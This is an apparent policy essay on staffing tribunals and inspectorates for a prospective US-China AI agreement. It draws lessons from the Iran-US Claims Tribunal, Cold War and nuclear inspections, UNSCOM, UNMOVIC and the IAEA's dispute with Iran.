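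The tribunal handled thousands of claims, though counts vary. *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* cites totals between 3,836 and 3,948, while the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* puts private American claims alone at about 4,700. Roughly 2,800 were small claims of less than $250,000 each. The governments settled most of these together in 1990, and an American commission then examined 3,066 of them and paid 1,066, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. Awards in contested cases ranged from $100, for an unused plane ticket, to $68.2 million before interest.

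The same data analysis puts the total paid to American claimants by 1998 at $2.14 billion, of which $495 million came from contested cases and the rest from settlements. Iran won around $1 billion in claims and counterclaims. In final awards, American claimants won at least something in 145 of 281 cases (52 per cent), while Iranian claimants won 9 of 32 (28 per cent). The gap doesn't prove bias, because the two sides brought different kinds of claims. But Iran saw its record as worse than this. Mangård recalled hearing that it counted a case as lost if the American party received a single dollar.

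### What the guaranteed money did

Americans who won awards could collect because the 1981 deal had set Iranian money aside. When the United States returned frozen assets held in American banks, half of each payment was to go into a security account at a Dutch bank until the account held $1 billion. After an award against Iran, Algeria's central bank told the Dutch bank to pay. If the account fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up.

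For years, Iran topped up the account used to pay awards whenever the balance fell below the $500 million minimum. But on 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance dropped to about $254 million, and Iran stopped restoring it to the minimum. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *United States v. Iran, Case A28* (2000), Iran argued that the account still held enough to cover the remaining private claims, which it valued at no more than $62 million before interest. The United States answered that the agreement required $500 million. The judges held that Iran was in breach but did not order it to pay. Iran's record was therefore good on awards, which a bank paid automatically, but poorer on its obligation to add new money to the account.

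Awards against the United States had no equivalent account, so American payments are a better test of the tribunal's own authority. The record is mixed. In 1992 an American appeals court refused to enforce an award that Iran had won against the company Avco. The tribunal later held the United States responsible and ordered it to pay about $5 million. In 2014, according to the American Society of International Law, the tribunal awarded Iran $842,468.14 for legal costs that the United States had wrongly forced on it.

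A larger award followed in 2020, when the judges ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. Smyth (2026), in *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*, could not tell whether the United States had complied. According to an Iranian state media report, reposted as *US Deposits $43 Million Compensation in Iran's Account*, it paid $43 million, including interest. Iran had a propaganda motive for announcing a victory, but it would be odd for Iran to invent an American payment.

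The account is also part of the reason Iran was patient. If Iran had boycotted the hearings, the judges could have kept making awards and the bank would have kept paying them from the account, so Iran did better by turning up to argue.

But the money alone was not enough. Somebody had to decide when to release it, and a bench split evenly between Iranians and Americans would have disagreed about nearly every large claim. The judges also had to protect the account. In 1983 they refused to approve a settlement that would have paid the claimant far more than the original claim. The neutral judges produced a very large number of decisions that neither government repudiated. They also deserve some credit for the settlements, since parties bargain more seriously when a ruling is coming.

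An AI agreement could copy the account by having both governments deposit money, or perhaps advanced chips, with a third country. A deposit would work well for modest breaches, such as late declarations, but badly for a secret training run that a government thought might decide its military future, since no plausible deposit would be worth as much.

By 2026 the tribunal had finished the private claims, and only disputes between the two governments were left. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) describes the partial settlement of one dispute in January 2016, when the United States returned $400 million that Iran had paid for weapons before the revolution, plus $1.3 billion in interest. Smyth notes that the cash arrived as Iran released five Americans, and Republicans called it ransom. The tribunal heard the largest remaining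 case in 2019 and had not ruled on it by February 2026.

In May, Iran filed a new case over American sanctions, threats of force and attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026). The case reportedly relies on a 1981 American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs (Doughty Street Chambers, *Case A-34*). In a similar case, pending since 1996, the United States has argued that the pledge was only a political statement. The new case may wait years for a hearing, but Iran could file it without asking for American consent because claims about the meaning of the 1981 declarations have no deadline.

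The tribunal does not quite fit Posner and Yoo's description of it as dependent. The governments choose most of its members, but they consented in advance to a whole class of future cases. The American judges also served for an average of 15 years, compared with about 10 for the neutral judges and under 8 for the Iranians.

### Counting the votes

If each government's three appointees on a bench of nine vote together, either side needs two of the three neutrals to reach a majority of five, so a majority of the neutrals in effect decides the case. The bench of five at Geneva worked the same way, with each side appointing one member instead of three.

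Having three neutrals limits the damage one bad neutral can do. Suppose one always favours side A and, in a close case, the other two are each equally likely to vote either way. A then needs only one of those two votes, and its chance of winning is three in four. In a chamber of three where the biased neutral has the deciding vote, A wins every time. A's advantage on the larger bench is smaller still if the two fair neutrals tend to agree, as people who have heard the same evidence often do.

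In a chamber of three, the neutral member needs the vote of one of the partisans. Suppose the American member values a claim at $10 million, the neutral at $6 million, and the Iranian at nothing. If the Iranian would sign an award of $6 million to avoid a higher one, the neutral can seek either colleague's vote and doesn't need to raise the figure. But if the Iranian refuses to sign any award, the neutral needs the American's vote, and the American can hold out for $7 million or $8 million. A partisan who always dissents can therefore hurt the side that appointed them.

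Something like this happened in an early case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal over property that Iran had taken from an American housing company. The American member, Howard Holtzmann, thought the draft ruling had many errors and dated the taking far too late. But the Iranian member, Kashani, had dissented, and the ruling needed two votes, so Holtzmann reluctantly voted with the president.

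Accounts differ on how often the Iranian members refused to compromise. Jeffrey Bleich, a former assistant to Holtzmann, wrote that none of them had ever voted to award damages to an American or to reject an Iranian's claim. His account comes from the American side, and members of a bloc did not always vote together. In the 2000 ruling on the security account, one of the three Iranian members signed with a concurring opinion and another concurred in part.

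There are two ways to stop this bargaining. One is to let the presiding arbitrator decide alone if there is no majority, as the International Chamber of Commerce does in its large commercial arbitration system. The other is to ask yes-or-no questions. If a chamber has to decide whether a training run exceeded the limit, at least one partisan will agree with the neutral, whichever answer the neutral gives, unless somebody abstains. An AI agreement that broke each complaint into such questions and barred abstentions would leave the partisans much less to bargain over.

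A panel with equal numbers from each side and no neutral member can reach a decision only if someone votes against their own side. In 1903 six "impartial jurists", three from each side, decided the border between Alaska and Canada. The United States sent three politicians, including a serving senator and the secretary of war. The British side sent two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, England's Lord Chief Justice, who voted with the Americans to give them a 4 to 2 majority. The two Canadians refused to sign the decision, and many in Canada believed that Britain had sacrificed their claim to please Washington. If all six members had voted with their own side, the panel would have deadlocked, as the American and Soviet delegates did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

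### National bias

These calculations assume that partisans are loyal and neutrals are fair. The research suggests that the assumption about partisans is nearly right, but the one about neutrals calls for caution.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo examined the Court's votes since it began work in 1946. Judges voted for their home country about 90 per cent of the time. An unbiased judge would do so about half the time if the cases were evenly matched. The preference remained when the researchers allowed for other differences between the parties, a check they needed because a state might win more often by having stronger cases.

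They also found that judges whose own countries were not involved tended to favour states about as rich as their own and, less clearly, states with similar political systems. Regional and military alliances seemed to matter little. The Nicaragua judgment fits this pattern, since the three judges who voted against the main findings came from the United States, Britain and Japan. But one case can't establish the pattern, and the British judge's objection rested largely on the American treaty exclusion, a respectable legal ground.

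On a court of 15, judges' loyalty to their own countries usually changes the margin but not the result, particularly since a party without a judge of its own nationality may add one for the case. Judges' preference for countries similar to their own is a bigger problem when two rivals are choosing neutrals. The United States may consider a Swiss or Swedish judge neutral, while China may consider the same judge part of the American camp.

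Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) is more encouraging. It examined European Court of Human Rights judgments in which at least one judge had dissented. Voeten found some evidence that judges favoured their own governments, especially when their future careers were insecure, but no evidence that they systematically favoured their country's allies or cultural neighbours. The judges differed mostly in how much deference they thought any government deserved. Judges from formerly communist countries were more likely than others to find violations by the governments of those countries, including their own.

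The two courts may differ because human rights cases usually set a private person against a state, so a judge has no rival country to vote for. A US–China panel would be more like the International Court of Justice in this respect. Voeten's sample also leaves out unanimous judgments, so it probably makes judges look more divided than they are across the court's whole caseload.

Party-appointed arbitrators seem at least as loyal as national judges. Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and states and found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. Parties may choose people who already agree with them, but the appointment itself evidently also changes how people judge. Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev ran an experiment in which some 250 arbitration professionals judged the same imaginary case after being told, at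 random, which side had appointed them, and they leaned towards that side.

Two rivals therefore can't rely on a candidate's nationality or good character, and have to agree on who is chosen. Each government could propose a long list of candidates and choose some neutrals from the other's list. If they drew lots for individual cases, they could include only people both had approved, which would avoid the problem with the Jay Treaty's lottery. They would also do better to agree on the roster before the first accusation.

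The appointing authority should be chosen with the same care. Treaties often give the job to whoever holds a certain office, so that person's nationality is left to chance. The president of the International Court of Justice was Chinese from 2003 to 2006, American from 2021 to 2024, and Japanese from 2025. China's complaint about the South China Sea panel concerned such an officeholder. Washington and Beijing could instead name a particular person, with two or three agreed successors, or spread the appointments among several countries, as the 1871 treaty did.

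### Terms of office and published votes

A judge who wants a second term has a reason to please the governments that grant it, at least if they can see how the judge voted. Dunoff and Pollack (2015), in *International Judicial Dissent*, asked why some international courts publish dissents while others suppress them. They went on to argue that court designers face a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can have at most two of three properties in full: independence (judges decide on the facts and the law), accountability (chiefly through reappointment), and transparency (outsiders can see how each judge voted).

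| Court | Term | Individual votes | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Justice | 6 years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | 9 years, not renewable | Published | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | 9 years, renewable | Published | Independence, at least potentially |

Judges on the human rights court, whose votes are published, used to serve renewable six-year terms. In 2004 the court's member states agreed to a single nine-year term, which fits Voeten's finding about insecure careers. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body tried to protect its members by keeping dissents rare and anonymous, but their terms were short and renewable, and the United States blocked reappointments over rulings it disliked.

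Dunoff and Pollack argue that renewable terms and public votes together create a standing threat to judges, though individual judges may resist it. They base this partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges. The trilemma also depends on judges wanting to keep their jobs, and many do seek and win second terms.

Published dissents make the majority answer the best arguments on the other side, and they show the losing government that somebody made its case. Cockburn's dissent gave the British public a detailed defence of their country along with advice to accept the result. But Shafeiei's filings gave Tehran plenty of material for attacking the tribunal.

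Votes would be hard to keep secret on a panel with party appointees. In a chamber of three, everyone can guess how the party appointees voted, so any decision reveals the neutral's vote. On a bench of nine with three neutrals, a 5–4 result would show that one neutral had broken from the other two without showing which, but a 6–3 result would reveal how all three voted. Hiding the names would therefore protect the neutrals only when they disagreed.

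The remaining option is to give up reappointment, at least for neutrals. They could serve one long term that neither government can shorten or renew. They could also sign their opinions, with secret evidence kept in a separate annex. The governments would keep their influence through their own appointees, whom they could replace between cases but not during one. After leaving the panel, a neutral might still hope for work from one of the two governments or its companies. Banning such work for several years would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but good candidates would accept the ban only if the pay or pension made up for the lost income.

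## Staffing the inspectorate

Inspectors with divided loyalties may make bad decisions, as judges may, but they can also pass secrets to their own government. Governments have therefore bargained hard over who may inspect them. AI makes the choice harder because the people best able to tell whether a company has trained a forbidden model could also learn the most from a rival's laboratory.

### Inspectors from the rival

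The INF Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet officers inspect each other's missile bases. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, then 10. A team of up to ten gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing and named the site only after it arrived. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, which was long enough to lock away documents but not to hide a missile base. Up to 30 Americans could also live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

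*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 1988 the United States set up an agency that trained American inspectors and escorted Soviet ones. New START later dropped permanent monitoring at factories and allowed 18 inspections a year, with at least 32 hours' notice.

When two governments inspect each other, each believes its own officers. But a finding by American inspectors may convince only the United States and its allies, and the visits depend on relations between the two governments. In June 2023, after Russia suspended New START, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

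### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other, but through a shared agency, ABACC. Both had secretly built uranium enrichment plants under military rule. When they agreed in 1990 to open their nuclear sites, they planned only for their nuclear commissions to inspect each other, according to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. They exchanged lists of facilities and material in January 1991 and began visits before signing a formal treaty. They created ABACC later that year.

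IPS, a news agency, reported that ABACC had a permanent staff of 20 and could call on 45 inspectors from Brazil and 45 from Argentina. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. They collect their instructions, equipment and metal seals from ABACC, visit the plant with its operator, then return to file a report and hand back any unused seals. ABACC carries out the inspections jointly with the IAEA. It lists 51 facilities in Argentina and 26 in Brazil.

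With a shared office, both governments work from the same records, and a small permanent staff can draw on experts who otherwise work in their own country's nuclear industry. Each side might go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment, but the IAEA's presence makes that harder.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, is a less encouraging precedent for Washington and Beijing than it looks. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* recounts that Argentina and Brazil had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and that their presidents had a warm relationship by the mid-1980s. The inspections deepened trust that already existed, whereas inspections between Washington and Beijing would have to create it while each government tries to hold back the other's technology.

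### The neutrals in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or weapons, and it set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. A country qualified as neutral as long as its forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led United Nations Command picked Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China picked Poland and Czechoslovakia.

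The commission had four members, two from each bloc, and nobody to break a tie. It sent teams to five ports of entry on each side and kept others ready to investigate complaints. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) describes how little the teams saw in the North. They had to announce checks two hours ahead and could not read original documents. The trains they examined always matched North Korea's declarations exactly. On one visit to the border town of Sinuiju, the head of the Swedish delegation found boxes of apples and some scrap metal.

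In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a team to visit an airfield where it suspected North Korea was hiding fighter planes smuggled in after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When the team arrived it found no transport crates, and the base commander refused to show the log that might have established when the fighters there had arrived. The Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the planes dated from the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission sent no report.

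The South was more open at first, but from April 1954 it imposed similar restrictions. American officers suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak teams of spying, and a South Korean police chief warned them that he could not guarantee their safety.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. The northern side was willing to withdraw the teams at the ports if the commission could still send mobile teams, but the Command refused, according to the US State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. The teams pulled out within two weeks. In a report to the UN that the US State Department summarised, the Command called the suspension a "remedial step" against a party that had broken its side of a contract.

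That was partly true. Even the Swedes thought the inspections useless, and their general had wanted to abolish the commission since early 1954. But the armistice allowed changes only if both sides agreed, and the UN Command had its own reasons for wanting the inspectors gone. In January 1955 its commander had proposed abolishing the commission, and in June 1957 the Command abandoned the ban on new weapons, which cleared the way for nuclear arms in the South.

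A jointly chosen fifth member could have broken the ties over what to report, as the neutral arbitrators did at Geneva in 1872, but it could not have made the North open its files or the South drop its plans to rearm.

### International civil servants

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employ their own inspectors, who are not supposed to take orders from any government. A state can still refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA proposes inspectors by name and nationality. The state has 30 days to reply, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors working there. The agency objected strongly but conceded that its agreement with Iran formally allowed this.

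The OPCW has a better rule. It sends its members a list of inspectors, and a member that does not object within 30 days has accepted them. A government can keep out an inspector it distrusts, but it cannot remove anyone from the team once it knows that an inspection is coming, so it can't base its objection on who is about to inspect what.

The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years. This protects their independence, as it does for judges who cannot be reappointed, and spreads the jobs among more countries. But the limit forces people out when they know the sites best, and the organisation has had to rehire former inspectors to recover some of their experience. The IAEA normally aims for a similar limit but makes more exceptions. Neither approach is obviously right, because an inspector who has visited the same plant for 15 years is hard to fool but may also have become friends with the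 people who work there.

### How UNSCOM lost its credibility

The case that did most to discredit borrowed inspectors was the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM. The Security Council set it up in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Many of those involved expected the job to last about a year, according to a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

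UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from governments, which went on paying their salaries. The inspectors came mainly from the United States, Russia and western Europe, which knew most about the weapons involved, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, defended the arrangement in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000). He said the Security Council had wanted good people quickly and no permanent bureaucracy, and that the borrowed staff had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff.

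UNSCOM's inspectors achieved a great deal. A review panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported that they had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). They had also supervised or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, some of them unfilled, and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. They uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995, and oversaw the destruction of its main plant. But Iraq had declared most of the weapons, as Hans Blix, who later led UNMOVIC, pointed out in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*.

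Ekeus found that routine visits to known factories caused few quarrels, but searches for undeclared sites led to confrontations. Iraq's security services, which also guarded Saddam Hussein, were hiding evidence from the inspectors. UNSCOM therefore wanted to listen to the services' radio traffic, and the United States supplied the equipment.

In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the listening operation to learn about Hussein's security, which helped it choose targets for its air strikes the previous month. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the administration gave the intelligence about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy and kept the rest. American officials blamed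 Iraq for using the same people to protect its leader and its weapons.

Individual inspectors also came under suspicion. Åke Sellström, a Swede who had served with UNSCOM, thought some colleagues had probably spied for their governments. According to the NZ Herald, he recalled one who made too many copies of documents and others who visited their embassies at night. In *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, Iraq's UN ambassador, Aldouri (2002), cited a Swedish interview in which Ekeus reportedly spoke of American spies posing as experts. Iraq had an interest in publicising this, but Ekeus had little reason to damage his own record by saying it.

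Making every inspector a UN employee would not by itself have prevented the eavesdropping, because an American agency controlled the equipment and saw everything it collected. Borrowed staff did, however, make Iraq's accusations easier to believe.

Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years. It stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the routine monitoring that October, before these reports appeared, so they did not cause Iraq's break with UNSCOM. The scandal did more damage in the Security Council, where Russia, France and China already wanted to lift the sanctions. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. That December the Council replaced the commission, with those three countries abstaining.

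### What UNMOVIC changed

The organisational plan for the new commission, UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000), made most of its staff UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Other specialists trained with UNMOVIC, joined a roster, and received UN contracts when the commission called them up.

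UNMOVIC did break with governments in its hiring. It did not have to tell the British government whom it hired, so in October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that "as far as we are aware" seven Britons worked there full-time, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 October 2002 vol 391 c35W* (2002).

Former UNSCOM staff had to apply alongside everyone else. Some governments wanted none of them back, but Blix insisted on keeping some of their knowledge. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, he promised to throw out anyone he found working for another agency. Newcomers had five weeks of general training, including Iraqi history and culture, before they specialised. They also practised with people posing as officials who were hiding mock missiles, according to Time's *Who Are Those Inspectors*.

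Reporting changed as well. UNMOVIC received intelligence from governments through a single office and gave none in return. A College of Commissioners, made up of diplomats and weapons experts, advised the chairman on his quarterly reports to the Security Council. Inspectors had to report any refusal of access at once.

Blix said afterwards that Iraq had never refused UNMOVIC access, whereas it had often refused UNSCOM. But Iraq was facing an American invasion by the time UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in November 2002, and it might have let UNSCOM in too. Iraqi officials still sometimes called the inspectors spies. *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004) reports that Blix thought Hussein had good reason to fear that inspectors would pass the location of conventional weapons to foreign intelligence agencies, which could use it to pick targets.

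The new rules had drawbacks. Many of the recruits had never worked in Iraq, and critics writing in The New York Times predicted that intelligence agencies would stop sharing information if they got nothing back. But Blix received more intelligence after the Council passed a tougher resolution, although very little of it proved useful.

UNMOVIC's staffing addressed a fair complaint, and Blix felt that the Security Council supported him to the end. But the staffing did not make UNMOVIC credible to both sides, since Iraq still suspected its inspectors and the United States invaded before they had finished. An AI body should copy UNMOVIC's employment rules but should not expect them to produce trust by themselves.

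### Who could inspect AI?

The number of inspectors depends on the method. Suppose an agreement covered 40 data centres. Keeping two inspectors at each one around the clock, as the missile treaties did at factory gates, would take about 400 people, because each post needs roughly five people to fill it. Having teams of six visit each centre four times a year would take about 50 people, if each visit and its paperwork took two weeks.

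Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that within a few years governments could verify rules about computation in data centres. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive data without exposing it. Much of the human work would suit data-centre engineers and hardware-security specialists, who could count chips, trace cables and check the equipment for tampering.

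The scarce skill is understanding a company's code and logs well enough to judge whether it has resumed an old training run or started a new one. Inspectors doing this work should preferably have trained a very large model before. Few organisations outside the leading companies can afford to train one, so most people with recent experience have probably worked for one of those companies. People who test models independently often come from them too. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Beth Barnes, who founded the American testing organisation METR, came from OpenAI.

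No public count appears to exist of how many potential inspectors have worked for American or Chinese laboratories. The available evidence suggests that fewer have worked for both than one might hope. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Research on verification leans toward institutions outside China; none of the 27 authors listed by Harack and colleagues gives a Chinese affiliation.

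Third countries have plenty of engineers but fewer of these specialists. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 42 per cent worked in the United States, 28 per cent in China and 30 per cent elsewhere, though these figures are now old. The last group is large, but some of its members work in American companies' offices in London or Zurich, and many others live in countries allied with the United States. If Beijing objected to a Japanese judge appointing arbitrators, it would probably object to a former Google engineer from London reading Chinese training logs.

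The nuclear test ban treaty would exclude nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from an inspection team. Applied to AI, that rule would leave out most of the best-qualified people, though it would still be workable for counting chips.

Conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. An inspector should not own shares in an AI developer, but employees of private laboratories often hold shares that they cannot easily sell. Inspectors also should not inspect a recent employer or its close competitors, which could bar someone who recently worked for one of the largest developers from inspecting nearly all of them.

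An inspector's next job is another possible conflict of interest. Suppose a body employs 100 inspectors on four-year terms at $300,000 a year, and continues to pay former inspectors their full salary for two years if they stay away from AI companies. About 25 would leave each year, so the body would be paying about 50 former inspectors at any time. That would add $15 million a year to a $30 million salary bill, which is trivial compared with the cost of the data centres it inspects.

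Recruitment is the larger difficulty. In 2025 Britain's institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, while Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million. Most candidates would never see an offer like Meta's, but a good engineer could still lose a lot of money by becoming an inspector. Two years away from such a fast-moving field would also leave that person's knowledge out of date. A long ban before joining would likewise leave the body with inspectors who understand the previous generation of models. A one-year ban on working for any developer, and a longer one on inspecting a former employer, would probably be a better compromise.

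Combining methods looks more practical than relying on any one. Third-country engineers employed by the body could do most of the work. Each rival could post its own people at the other's data-centre gates, as at Votkinsk, to count the chips going in and out without seeing the computations. For disputed training runs, an American and a Chinese specialist could read the same logs under a third-country team leader. The leader would have to send both governments a report even if the specialists disagreed, because otherwise either specialist could block it, as the blocs did in Korea.

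The body would also need to limit how many inspectors each government could refuse. If only 12 people on a roster of 60 could interpret training logs, a government that refused eight of them would remove two-thirds of that expertise while appearing to accept nearly everyone. The body could allow each side a small number of refusals per speciality and require that they be used before anyone requested an inspection.

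## Handling evidence, secrets and intelligence

Even an inspector with no ties to a rival government will see information the host has good reason to keep secret. A log that can show whether a company resumed an old training run also shows how the company trains its models, which is information its competitors would want. Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and consider it the central political difficulty for some of the AI agreements they studied.

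### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host of a challenge inspection to clear papers off desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The host may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of visiting them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered has no banned purpose.

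Letting inspectors see only a few randomly chosen rooms keeps most of a site private on any one visit. If a site has 20 rooms and one contains forbidden equipment, inspectors who pick five have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. After four such visits the chance is 68 per cent, provided the host can't move the equipment in between.

Under managed access, inspectors at a data centre could count chips and trace cables while the host kept the screens covered. But it works badly for training logs, because the entries that would settle a dispute are often the ones the company most wants to hide.

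### Instruments that both sides can believe

Nuclear scientists had a similar problem with warheads. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium, but the full reading reveals details of the weapon's design. So the scientists built "information barriers", which analyse the reading inside a closed system and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Cankaya describes two in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. One, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to examine.

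Every such device has to protect the host's secrets and give the inspector a true result. It could leak secrets by storing the full reading for someone to collect later, or it could be rigged to show a pass whatever is in the container. Each side will worry about a device built by the other, because the host could gain from a false pass and the inspector from a leak.

Making many identical copies of the measuring device helps with both worries. The inspector picks some at random to take home and dismantle, and the host keeps the one that measured the warhead. If the host has rigged four copies out of 20 and the inspector dismantles ten, the chance of missing all four is about 4 per cent.

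That assumes experts can recognise a rigged chip. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing trace impurities in the silicon, which adds no circuitry and is very hard to spot even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Software has one advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see. Lawfare pointed out that programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only the agreed result, and that both governments can read every line before it runs. But both governments would still have to trust the chip that runs the code and whoever made it.

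### Tips from intelligence services

None of this helps with a site that inspectors don't know about. Spies, defectors and satellites often reveal hidden sites, and a body that refused such help would mostly inspect what governments had chosen to declare. But a government that supplies a tip usually wants a particular result. It may stay silent about its allies or pass on a forgery, and it may expect intelligence in return, as the United States got from the listening equipment it provided for inspections in Iraq.

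Governments are also reluctant to share evidence because it may expose its source. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued that an international body can ease this problem if it can act on secrets without spreading them. In their data, governments gave the IAEA more intelligence once the agency had become better at protecting it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell.

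The finding about facilities is harder to accept than the one about sharing, because several governments gave up nuclear programmes around the end of the Cold War for reasons of their own. Carnegie and Carson also warned that sharing gives well-informed governments a quiet influence over the agency. In a body for the United States and China, tips from both sides would help balance that influence, though each government would still inform only on the other.

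A reasonable rule would let inspectors use a tip to choose where to look, but never as proof of a breach. The body would then have to find its own evidence, and a false tip would lead to an unnecessary visit but would not damage the accused's reputation.

### Iran and the atomic agency

The IAEA's long dispute with Iran began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare the enrichment plant at Natanz, because no nuclear material had arrived there. Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and by 2005 the agency had tested parts from Pakistan and largely accepted this explanation. Iran had hidden a great deal else, but it would have been wrong to treat those traces as proof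 that it was making a bomb.

The next tip, from the United States, was harder to check. It consisted of documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on a warhead. Iran called them forgeries. Some of the governments supplying such material would not let the agency give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer charges based on documents it could not read in full. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009.

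In 2018 Israel stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, partly by following up information of this kind. This was a much better use of intelligence, because the finding rested on the agency's own samples. But Iran did not explain the particles to the agency's satisfaction. In a 2021 statement quoted by Crisis Group, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, complained that questions about four locations had gone unresolved for about two years. Grossi also warned that Iran was denying inspectors access to the agency's monitoring equipment.

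Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, a day after the agency's board found Iran in breach, and the United States joined by bombing Iran's enrichment plants. Iran had just told the agency about another plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

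Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections there, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran in November 2025. Iran let inspectors into each undamaged site at least once between June 2025 and late February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader.

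A deal between Washington and Tehran did not settle whether inspectors would get access. In June 2026 IAEA chief Grossi said that it gave them access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister denied any plan to admit them (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). As of November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant.

Western governments argue that Iran is breaking a binding promise. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, according to a report quoted by The Korea Times (2026). Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed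 nuclear sites*, Murphy (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

Iran argues that nobody can expect normal inspections of places under threat of bombing. It told the IAEA that talks could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

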